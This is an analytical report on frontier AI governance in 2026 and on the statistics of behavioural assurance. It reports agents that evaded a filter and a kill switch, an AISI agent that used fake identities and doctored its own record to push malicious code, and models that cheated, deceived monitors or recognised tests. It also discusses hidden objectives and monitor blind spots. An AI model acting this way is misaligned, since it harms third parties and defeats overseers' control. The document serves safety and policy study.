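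The companies now mostly support pausing together. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute objects that these proposals require several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on verifiable terms. No company has promised to pause first, and the proposals do not specify what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

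### The pauses of 2026

Companies paused work that summer without waiting for their rivals. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra and paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

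Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that an agent in a training run got past a filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools. *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* (Tom's Hardware) adds that an agent had failed to respond to a "kill switch". Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised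 scope in internal tests. It is unclear how long the training pause lasted.

The frameworks probably required only some of this. If OpenAI treated Astra as Critical from 7 August, its rule on safeguards during development required it to stop any internal work that lacked those safeguards. The same rule may have applied to the September pause, since OpenAI had by then designated Astra as Critical and an agent had just got past its controls.

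The two-week pause in August is harder to connect to OpenAI's framework, because the pause followed an incident and the framework's conditions depend mainly on what a model can do. Anthropic had even less of an obligation to pause and seems to have done so by choice, since version 3.4 of its policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

These pauses are evidence of restraint. They also count against the claim that stopping alone would do a company too much harm, at least for a pause of a few weeks, since OpenAI resumed and released Astra in early September. But they came after agents had broken into other organisations, whereas the frameworks were meant to stop companies before harm occurred. A company that pauses voluntarily can also decide for itself when to resume, on evidence that only its own staff have seen.

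### How outsiders score the companies

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54%. The field's youth therefore cannot fully explain the low scores, because other AI companies had already written much better commitments.

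The gap was widest in governance, where combining the best practices would give a score of 75% but the median was 20%. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75% here because of its Responsible Scaling Officer, and no other company scored above 25%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. On defining how much risk is acceptable, every company scored below 25%, usually because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

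These scores are based on documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The scores also show only whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and the study compares a new industry with some that have had decades of practice.

The Future of Life Institute also looks at conduct. For its summer 2026 index, seven experts graded evidence on 37 indicators, collected up to 3 June.

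| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Each of the top four companies got a grade for its framework at least as high as its overall grade. This fits the institute's complaint that companies talk about safety better than they practise it, though the overall grade also covers matters outside the frameworks, such as privacy and military use. The grades are expert opinions, and one of the seven reviewers runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The companies' ranking is probably more reliable than their exact grades.

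In 2023, AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as outside testing and the security of model weights. In a third study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their public evidence of keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little above half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero had disclosed no evidence of keeping the commitment. It may still have protected its weights well, but outsiders cannot check this because a voluntary commitment gives them no means to do so.

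### What state laws add

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, turned some of these promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish a framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The developer still writes the framework, so it can reduce its risk of a violation by promising less. Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

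Within weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI had rated High for cyberattacks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI denied the accusation. Under the new law, the complaint alleged a legal violation, whereas a year earlier it would have been only a criticism. It is unclear whether the state acted on the complaint.

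Legislators weakened the bill before it passed. The California State Assembly's analysis lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, exempted misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. For models they use internally, developers must send summaries of their risk assessments to the state, but the public cannot read these summaries.

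Another amendment narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state concluded the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, and this amendment may help explain why. The law was meant to give early warning of dangerous AI, but it did not require OpenAI to report the best-known case of AI agents attacking another company. OpenAI had earlier raised concerns about the bill but now wants the law to go further. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security.

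SB 53 does not require outside audits either. Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required them, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Wiener left audits out of SB 53 and predicted in February 2026 that they could return under the next governor.

California has since considered narrower steps. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* describes one bill that would create a framework for independent safety assessments and another that would set standards for AI auditors. These descriptions fit SB 813 and AB 1405. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Newsom had signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards by early October.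 It does not name them, so they may not be the same two. Standards for auditors would make audits more trustworthy, but would not by themselves require a developer to be audited.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not require audits. Its definitions, duties and enforcement are nearly identical to California's, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

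Illinois's law, SB 315, requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that developers must also run an internal channel where employees can raise concerns anonymously, with monthly updates to those who use it and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. Employees who fear retaliation have more protection in Illinois than in New York, whose law has no whistleblower provisions.

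The Illinois audit would mean developers could no longer go without an outside reviewer, but it would help much less if they could choose a lenient auditor. The value of a compliance audit also depends on what the framework promises, since an auditor could truthfully certify that a company had followed a very weak one.

All three states chose transparency over detailed technical rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than such rules can. This is a good argument against writing today's tests into law but a weaker one against audits, because an auditor can check a framework that changes every few months as long as each version is specific enough to check.

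### The European code

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A developer can show it complies by signing the code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Unlike the states, the EU therefore has some influence over what the framework contains.

The code also requires each signatory to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each serious risk, in addition to its own tests, with two exceptions. A signatory is exempt if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as another model that has already been through the process. It is also exempt if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

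Both exceptions are sensible, because repeating a full test on a minor update would waste the time of scarce evaluators. But NPR estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, which suggests that a company could often fail to find one in time. The developer is also the first to judge whether its model is as safe as an earlier one, which is part of what an outside test should establish.

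The code is less clear about competitors. Williams and colleagues read it as letting companies consider open models when setting security measures, but it is uncertain whether a company may lower its other safeguards for the same reason.

### The White House Accord

The US government has mostly opposed state laws on frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes, and President Trump signed an order in December 2025 aimed at blocking them. On 29 September 2026 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. CBS News quotes descriptions of it as a "joint commitment" and a "statement of principles" under which the companies voluntarily accept "robust internal controls".

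The Accord also covers an outside auditor and a board committee, so on paper it calls for more outside scrutiny than California or New York does. But no one can fine a company for ignoring it. The company risks mainly embarrassment, and only if someone finds out, whereas breaking SB 53 can bring a penalty even if the public never notices. The average score for the 2023 White House commitments was only a little above half after two years, which is a reason not to expect too much from the Accord.

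Congress could replace both the Accord and the state laws with a national rule, which OpenAI has asked for. It is unclear whether one proposal, the FRONTIER Act, has made any progress.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one for public nuisance and one under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta did not base the case on SB 53, the state's AI law, and news accounts of the suit mention neither that law nor the Preparedness Framework.

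The suit does concern OpenAI's promises in general. Bonta argues that the company made deceptive statements about safety while training models that cheated, deceived monitors and attacked third parties, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models in a flawed environment when it knew they were dangerous. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

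OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. It pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The fines would probably be small. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so each would owe $200,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, though it could count them differently. The state's other demands matter more. It wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes in how the company works, neither of which a framework can impose.

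Other legal tools work outside the frameworks. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that under the new arrangement the nonprofit's safety committee can control safety procedures and halt model releases. Critics told CalMatters that the for-profit company could still end up in charge in practice. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless it has third-party oversight, which would be much stricter than anything in OpenAI's own documents.

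If California wins its deception claim, any company that publishes a safety promise and ignores it could face a similar suit, even if no AI law applies. This would make specific promises more credible but also give companies a reason to make fewer of them, since it would be much harder to prove that a company had broken a promise that it "may" consult outside experts.

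## What behavioural assurance is and what it can show

Behavioural assurance concerns whether tests and use justify confidence that a model will act within stated limits. Most promises in the frameworks are about what the company will do, and a company can follow every procedure it has published and still lack grounds for this confidence.

### What the claim has to contain

Assurance comes from the engineering of systems such as aircraft controls and nuclear shutdown equipment. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, define it as the process of justifying a claim that a system will never, or only very rarely, behave in certain harmful ways. "Rarely" has to be stated as a number, such as no more than once in a million demands (occasions on which the system has to act). They call a limit of one in a thousand weak assurance and one in a million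 modest. The limit for fatal failures in aircraft and cars should be about one in a billion, and they suggest one in a trillion for existential risks from AI, though they describe these allocations as speculative.

For an AI model, such a claim has four parts: the behaviour, the conditions, the highest acceptable rate, and the confidence that the true rate is lower. A developer might claim, with 95% confidence, that its coding agent tries to get around a security control in fewer than one task in 10,000 when it works on the company's own code with its usual permissions. A claim that a model is "well aligned" leaves out all four parts, so hardly any result could prove it wrong.

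The conditions belong in the claim because the same software can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software on its own. A general-purpose model has no such fixed setting, so a developer can support a claim about one internal coding agent much more easily than one about a model that customers can connect to whatever they like.

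Four other kinds of evidence often appear beside behavioural assurance, and readers can easily mistake them for it.

| Kind of evidence | Question | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural assurance | Will the model act within stated limits? | The rate of out-of-scope attacks over many realistic tasks | Behaviour in conditions unlike those sampled |
| Capability testing | What can the model do? | Finishing a simulated attack on a company network | Whether it would attack unasked |
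| Assurance of safeguards | Would the protections around the model stop harm? | Attempts to jailbreak a classifier | How the model would act if the protections failed |
| Assurance of company process | Does the company do what it has promised? | A check that staff followed the release procedure | Whether the procedure led to a safe model |
| Evidence from internals | What happens inside the model when it acts? | A program that reads the model's internal activity for signs of deception | Whether the activity it detects really drives the behaviour |

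These can partly replace one another. METR, for example, accepted that Claude Opus 4 posed little risk of sabotage largely because its abilities were limited. Strong safeguards can also compensate for an unpredictable model. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this approach. They would trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that engineers can assure by conventional means.

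Some writers use "assurance" more broadly. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrow the word from accounting, where an audit checks a business's records and assurance also examines how the business produced them. An assurance report in this sense may contain much about how a company built its system but little about how often the system misbehaves.

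### The argument that behavioural tests are not enough

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that regulators rely on behavioural tests for more than such tests can establish. Their position paper, from May 2026, has three premises:

1. Rules on AI now demand evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden objectives.
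2. Behavioural methods, mainly evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), see only a model's outputs.
3. Outputs do not settle whether a model has those properties, because a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model without one.

They apply the conclusion only to claims with very serious consequences. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for questions such as bias, robustness and narrow abilities.

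They call the mismatch an "audit gap", meaning the difference between the access to a model that a rule's evidence requires and the access that independent verifiers can get. They use a scale with five levels of access: prompting the model, reading documents about it, seeing some of its internals, seeing all of them, and inspection by a state with legal powers. A claim, even a true one, has only "fragile assurance" if no independent party can reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim.

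Their survey has 21 entries. Seventeen are laws, codes and guidelines that 13 jurisdictions adopted after 2019, and the other four, including California's vetoed SB 1047, are for comparison. They rate an entry green if outsiders can routinely verify what it presupposes, amber if outsiders could do so with special access, and red if verifiers lack the necessary access at scale. No entry is wholly green. Singapore's AI Verify scheme comes closest, because tests can check most of its claims. The red entries are SB 1047, SB 53 and a group of provisions in the EU's AI Act, including one that requires human overseers to be able to interpret a system's output correctly.

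### Whether the rules ask for such proof

The premise about the rules is the weakest of the three. According to Seth and Sankarapu, SB 53 explicitly requires developers to describe their assessment of catastrophic risk in a transparency report and to report critical incidents within 15 days. They only infer that a developer must be able to rule out hidden objectives, because they think its report would not be meaningful otherwise. A developer could probably comply by honestly explaining how it looked for hidden objectives and how little it could conclude.

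The red rating for SB 53 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own definition. Under the paper's classification, the evidence that the law accepts consists of behavioural tests and documents. Outside evaluators can often obtain these, so the gap should be small. It is large only if one includes the access that the unstated claims would need.

The paper checks only four of the 21 entries against the legal texts. It also wrongly states that SB 53 has no civil penalties, when the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. It acknowledges that many of these rules may deliberately require a sound process instead of proof about the model.

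Developers' own risk assessments are better evidence that somebody needs this kind of proof. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued, partly from behavioural tests, that Claude Opus 4 was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions. That is a claim about a hidden property, so the difficulty that Seth and Sankarapu describe is real, though it mostly does not come from the law.

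### What outputs leave open

Behavioural methods by definition use only a model's outputs, but outside reviewers no longer have to rely on these methods alone. Seth and Sankarapu judged reviewers' access by the voluntary agreements of 2024 and 2025 and left out special arrangements. By November 2026, METR had roughly the same access at Anthropic as an employee working on risk, and Apollo Research could query partly trained models at OpenAI. The chain of thought is a borderline case, because it usually reveals more than a model's final answer but is still text the model produces.

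The claim that a model's outputs cannot establish its hidden properties has a mathematical basis. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers a finite set of tests and a model that can detect a signal that it is being tested. Suppose one model follows its developers' intentions everywhere, while another does so only when it detects the signal. If the signal is present in every test, both models produce each possible set of results with the same probability, so no analysis of the results can tell them apart.

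To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply whenever a prompt openly signalled an evaluation. The model always complied in those cases, but did so less reliably when prompts signalled one indirectly. Ordinary training methods can therefore produce such a model, though the experiment does not show that any developer has done so by accident.

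The proof also concerns a stronger claim than the one behavioural assurance makes. A developer that wants to establish an upper limit on how often its model attacks other systems does not need to know why it would. If the tests resembled real use so closely that the model could not tell the two apart, a deceptive model would have to misbehave in both or in neither. With enough realistic tests, a developer can therefore estimate an upper limit on how often a model acts on a hidden objective, even though outputs cannot prove that no such objective exists.

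### Whether evidence from inside the model can help

Seth and Sankarapu want legal texts to make clear how little behavioural tests can prove about hidden properties. They also want developers to add evidence from models' internals to the access they already give evaluators voluntarily. In their proposed pilot, a developer would make a specific claim, for example that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. It would support the claim with three kinds of internal evidence:

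- A linear probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, would predict whether a prompt will trigger a refusal.
- Activation patching, which replaces part of that activity with activity from a different prompt, would identify the components that cause the refusal.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training would show whether the training produced this mechanism.

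An independent verifier would repeat the work in a secure computing environment that keeps the model's weights sealed. The verifier or another independent body would set the minimum scores beforehand, and the verifier would publish the outcome even if the checks failed.

Some of these methods have worked well in experiments. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But even a probe this accurate would be hard to use if deception were rare. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, the probe would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case. Developers also have to train a probe on known examples, which they don't have for an undiscovered objective.

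Model size is another obstacle. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and small-scale patching are feasible today in secure environments for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but that full patching is not yet feasible for models with more than 405 billion. They conclude that research on models' internals is not yet mature enough to close the gap on its own.

The pilot also has a limit that they do not discuss. It accepts only claims that a verifier can test on a set of examples, such as a claim about refusals. A claim that a model has no hidden objectives cannot be tested this way, so even a completely successful pilot would leave their main question unanswered. Evidence from a model's internals is more promising for finding a hidden objective than for proving that none exists. In an exercise they describe, teams with tools for studying a model's internals were much better at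 uncovering hidden objectives than a team with less access.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

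The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were above the bound, the tester would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives the bound as 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50.

A tester needs about 300 trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 1%, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives a figure of roughly three billion for one in a billion. Running this many trials is very expensive when each one is a long task for an AI agent. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra on the UK institute's hardest simulated network cost $168. Three million runs at that price would cost about $500 million, and the tester would need still more if a single run failed.

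The same calculation applies to aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing alone would take about 115,000 years to support a claim of at most one failure in a billion hours. Engineers can test for far less time because they understand how the system works. If they are already 95% confident that it contains no faults, a period of testing without failures lets them expect failure-free operation for about ten times as long. Nobody understands the workings of a large AI model well enough to start with that confidence.

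Tests of ordinary size can support claims about common failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two hypotheses, one with a given rate of harmful answers and one with half that rate. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to any of them, that result is about 14 times as likely under a rate of 0.5% as under a rate of 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. The same result is only 1.3 times as likely under a rate of 0.05% as under a rate of 0.1%, which is very weak evidence for the lower rate.

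Developers do not always publish the numbers needed for this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) explains that a reported rate of 0% does not show that there were no failures unless the developer also gives the number of trials and its rounding rule. A count of tasks can also mislead, because some developers let a model attempt each task up to 30 times and record only whether it ever succeeded.

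### The UK institute's 122 runs

In July 2026, agents run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people and organisations, an incident that shows how the calculation works when failures occur. AISI had run seven models on two simulated networks, and 10 of the 122 runs contained unsanctioned actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created several fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. When its proposal was challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and the maintainer refused the code.

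Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.5% to 14.4%. Even if all 122 runs had been clean, the upper bound would have been 2.4%, far above one in a million.

The combined figure does not show the large differences between the models. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for only one of the 10 affected runs. AISI attributes all the remaining actions to Mythos 5, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

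| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | Up to 6.6% (one-sided) |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The 8.2% is therefore a total across models, not the failure rate of any one model. It would probably have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often and the others less.

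These intervals also understate the uncertainty, because the runs influenced one another and so provide less information than the same number of independent runs. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left behind. AISI traces most of the 19 recorded actions to one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent.

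The test conditions also differed from ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters, which are normally on when customers use these models. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within its intended scope, though some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly. AISI had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. The 8.2% rate is therefore a poor guide to how often customers would see such behaviour. But one confirmed case is enough to prove AISI's most important finding, that an agent can try to deceive real people without being told to.

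### When a model recognises the test

Testers can make runs more independent by removing whatever earlier agents left behind. Making the conditions representative is harder. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that testers would have to draw trials at random from the situations the system will meet in use, and reproduce those situations accurately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops statistical certificates for AI agents and warns that they depend on assumptions that audits do not test.

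Even well-chosen tests can fail to show how a model behaves in use if the model believes it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. Models have voiced this belief more often as training progressed. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over the course of its training. In an experimental OpenAI training run, evaluation awareness reportedly rose from 2% to 20.6%. Such figures may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

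Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and recognises a fraction *a* of tests at random. Only the remaining trials show how it acts when it thinks the situation is real, so the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to 3/((1 − *a*)*n*). If *a* is 2%, the difference is negligible. At 20.6%, the tester needs about 26% more trials to reach the same bound, and at 80%, five times as many.

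Models probably do not recognise tests at random. If they did, developers could compensate by running many more tests. But a scenario that gives a model an easy chance to steal its own weights may look staged, because such chances almost never arise in ordinary work. The model might then recognise nearly all the tests that matter most, and running more of the same kind would add almost no information.

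Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They gave each model 746 transcripts from both sources and asked up to five questions about each one, such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a practical purpose. They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.89, which means it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real exchange about 89% of the time. In each of the three closed model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest. All three companies have since released more capable models, which may be better at spotting tests.

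These scores measure what models can recognise when asked, not how often a model wonders unprompted whether it is being tested, or whether it then behaves differently. However, Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness and found that safety-relevant behaviour changed. The change need not make a model look safer, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may behave worse if it expects no real consequences. That could explain part of what happened in AISI's runs, though the evidence on what the agents believed is mixed.

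### Evidence from use

Records of real use avoid the problem of staged tests, and they can supply far more trials than any tester could run. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at once in August 2026. If each completed 100 tasks a day, the total would be three million a day. If the tasks were independent, a single day without failures would support an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate, at least for the work those agents were doing.

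Anthropic cannot easily tell whether a day was free of failures. Its staff read only a tiny share of the records that its monitors flag, and a model that concealed its misconduct might not trigger a flag. Unless the company knows how often its monitors miss failures, it can only put an upper limit on the failures it would have noticed. It could estimate the miss rate by planting known misconduct in the records, but the planted cases might be easier to spot than real misconduct by a capable model.

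Evidence from use also becomes available only after the model is deployed. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers can release a conventional system gradually, using each period of safe operation to justify the next. They consider this sound only if the engineers already have good reason to be confident in the design, and that confidence has to be reassessed after every significant change to the system. AI developers lack that initial confidence and often replace a model within months. Waiting to see whether a harm happens is not an acceptable test if society could not tolerate it even once.

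## Whether developers have committed to demonstrating behavioural assurance

A developer has committed to demonstrating behavioural assurance if it has promised, in a document it treats as governing, to show evidence that a model behaves within stated limits before a stated step, and has said what happens if it cannot. The step could be more training, use by the company's own staff, or public release. By early December 2026, probably none of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had made such a commitment. OpenAI had described the most demanding process, while xAI had published an actual limit, though a very loose one.

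A developer could pass the test by promising, for example, that staff will not use a new model with internet access until the company has shown with 95% confidence that the model tries to get around access controls in fewer than one task in 1,000. If the company cannot show this, the model stays in its sandbox. Keeping the promise would take about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. Outsiders could check the arithmetic and would know beforehand what a bad result meant.

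Safety frameworks rarely include a commitment to demonstrate behavioural assurance because companies built them around dangerous abilities. Under such a framework, a model that often lies counts as a problem only if it is also capable enough to be dangerous and the safeguards around it are too weak.

### Anthropic's risk reports

One of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns misaligned models in high-stakes settings, so the company has to discuss behaviour in the risk reports it promises to publish every three to six months. Much of its evidence comes from alignment assessments, in which staff test whether a model deceives people, sabotages work or cheats. The promise to publish is firm, and anyone can check whether Anthropic has kept it.

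Anthropic has not said how much misbehaviour would be too much. It rates the risk in words, and in August 2026 it raised its rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It had published no rule for what that change required or which rating would stop a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide what to do about a model, and Anthropic removed the pledge to pause from its policy in February 2026. When Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish its analysis, so staff may be using the model before the evidence is published.

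In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of safety cases and wrote that a safety case should ideally put a bound on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system. It stressed that the sketches were only outlines of an argument. A full case would need much more detailed numbers and could easily run to hundreds of pages. The sketches did not commit Anthropic to anything, and its risk reports use verbal ratings instead of a bound on probability.

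The company also delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Like the company's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones, this delay gives testers more time, but both periods end on a set date regardless of the test results.

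### OpenAI's frameworks and its safety-case proposal

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets High and Critical levels for three kinds of ability, but none for a tendency to misbehave. OpenAI added sandbagging and undermining safeguards to the framework in April 2025, according to its *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*. Both are research categories, which means OpenAI studies them without attaching the safeguards that come with a High or Critical rating. The framework also defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a model could mislead its users every day without causing harm near that level.

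When OpenAI published its Governance Framework in May 2026, it still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The Hugging Face attack followed in July, and in September an agent got past the internet restrictions on a training run.

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed something closer to behavioural assurance. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". The company was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

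Under the guidelines, the team responsible for a training run would first write a case covering alignment, containment and monitoring. AI agents and human reviewers would look for flawed tasks that a model could pass by cheating, to reduce the chance that training teaches bad behaviour. The team would also track whether the model recognises when it is being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that OpenAI wants "blocking thresholds" for such recognition. Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, so that training does not teach the model to hide bad intentions.

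Another member of the team then writes a dissent that identifies flaws in the case and independently estimates the risk. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, that the training team must respond to the dissent before the case goes to senior leaders. These are the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Once training has begun, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. OpenAI must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability. Auditors get enough access to verify the case, and OpenAI publishes its findings after a serious incident.

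These guidelines specify what happens when the evidence falls short, which most frameworks leave open. One doubtful executive can stop a run, which is a stronger check than a committee vote. However, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the company has apparently not published the values of its blocking thresholds. According to 卜's report, OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to change them. The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, so they do not require a safety case before staff use a model or before its release.

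A safety case for training may not establish much about the model's behaviour. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie a safety case to a given context, and during training that context is a sealed sandbox under constant monitoring. A team could reasonably argue that training is safe because the model could not escape and monitors would notice if it tried. That would be a good reason to let the run continue, but it is assurance about the safeguards, and the team could provide it without showing that the model behaves well.

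In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Thezvi thought the proposal was far ahead of existing practice but doubted that following all of it would be a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard blocked it or the model strategically gave up. This matters for behavioural assurance because a blocked attempt shows how a model behaves as clearly as a successful one does.

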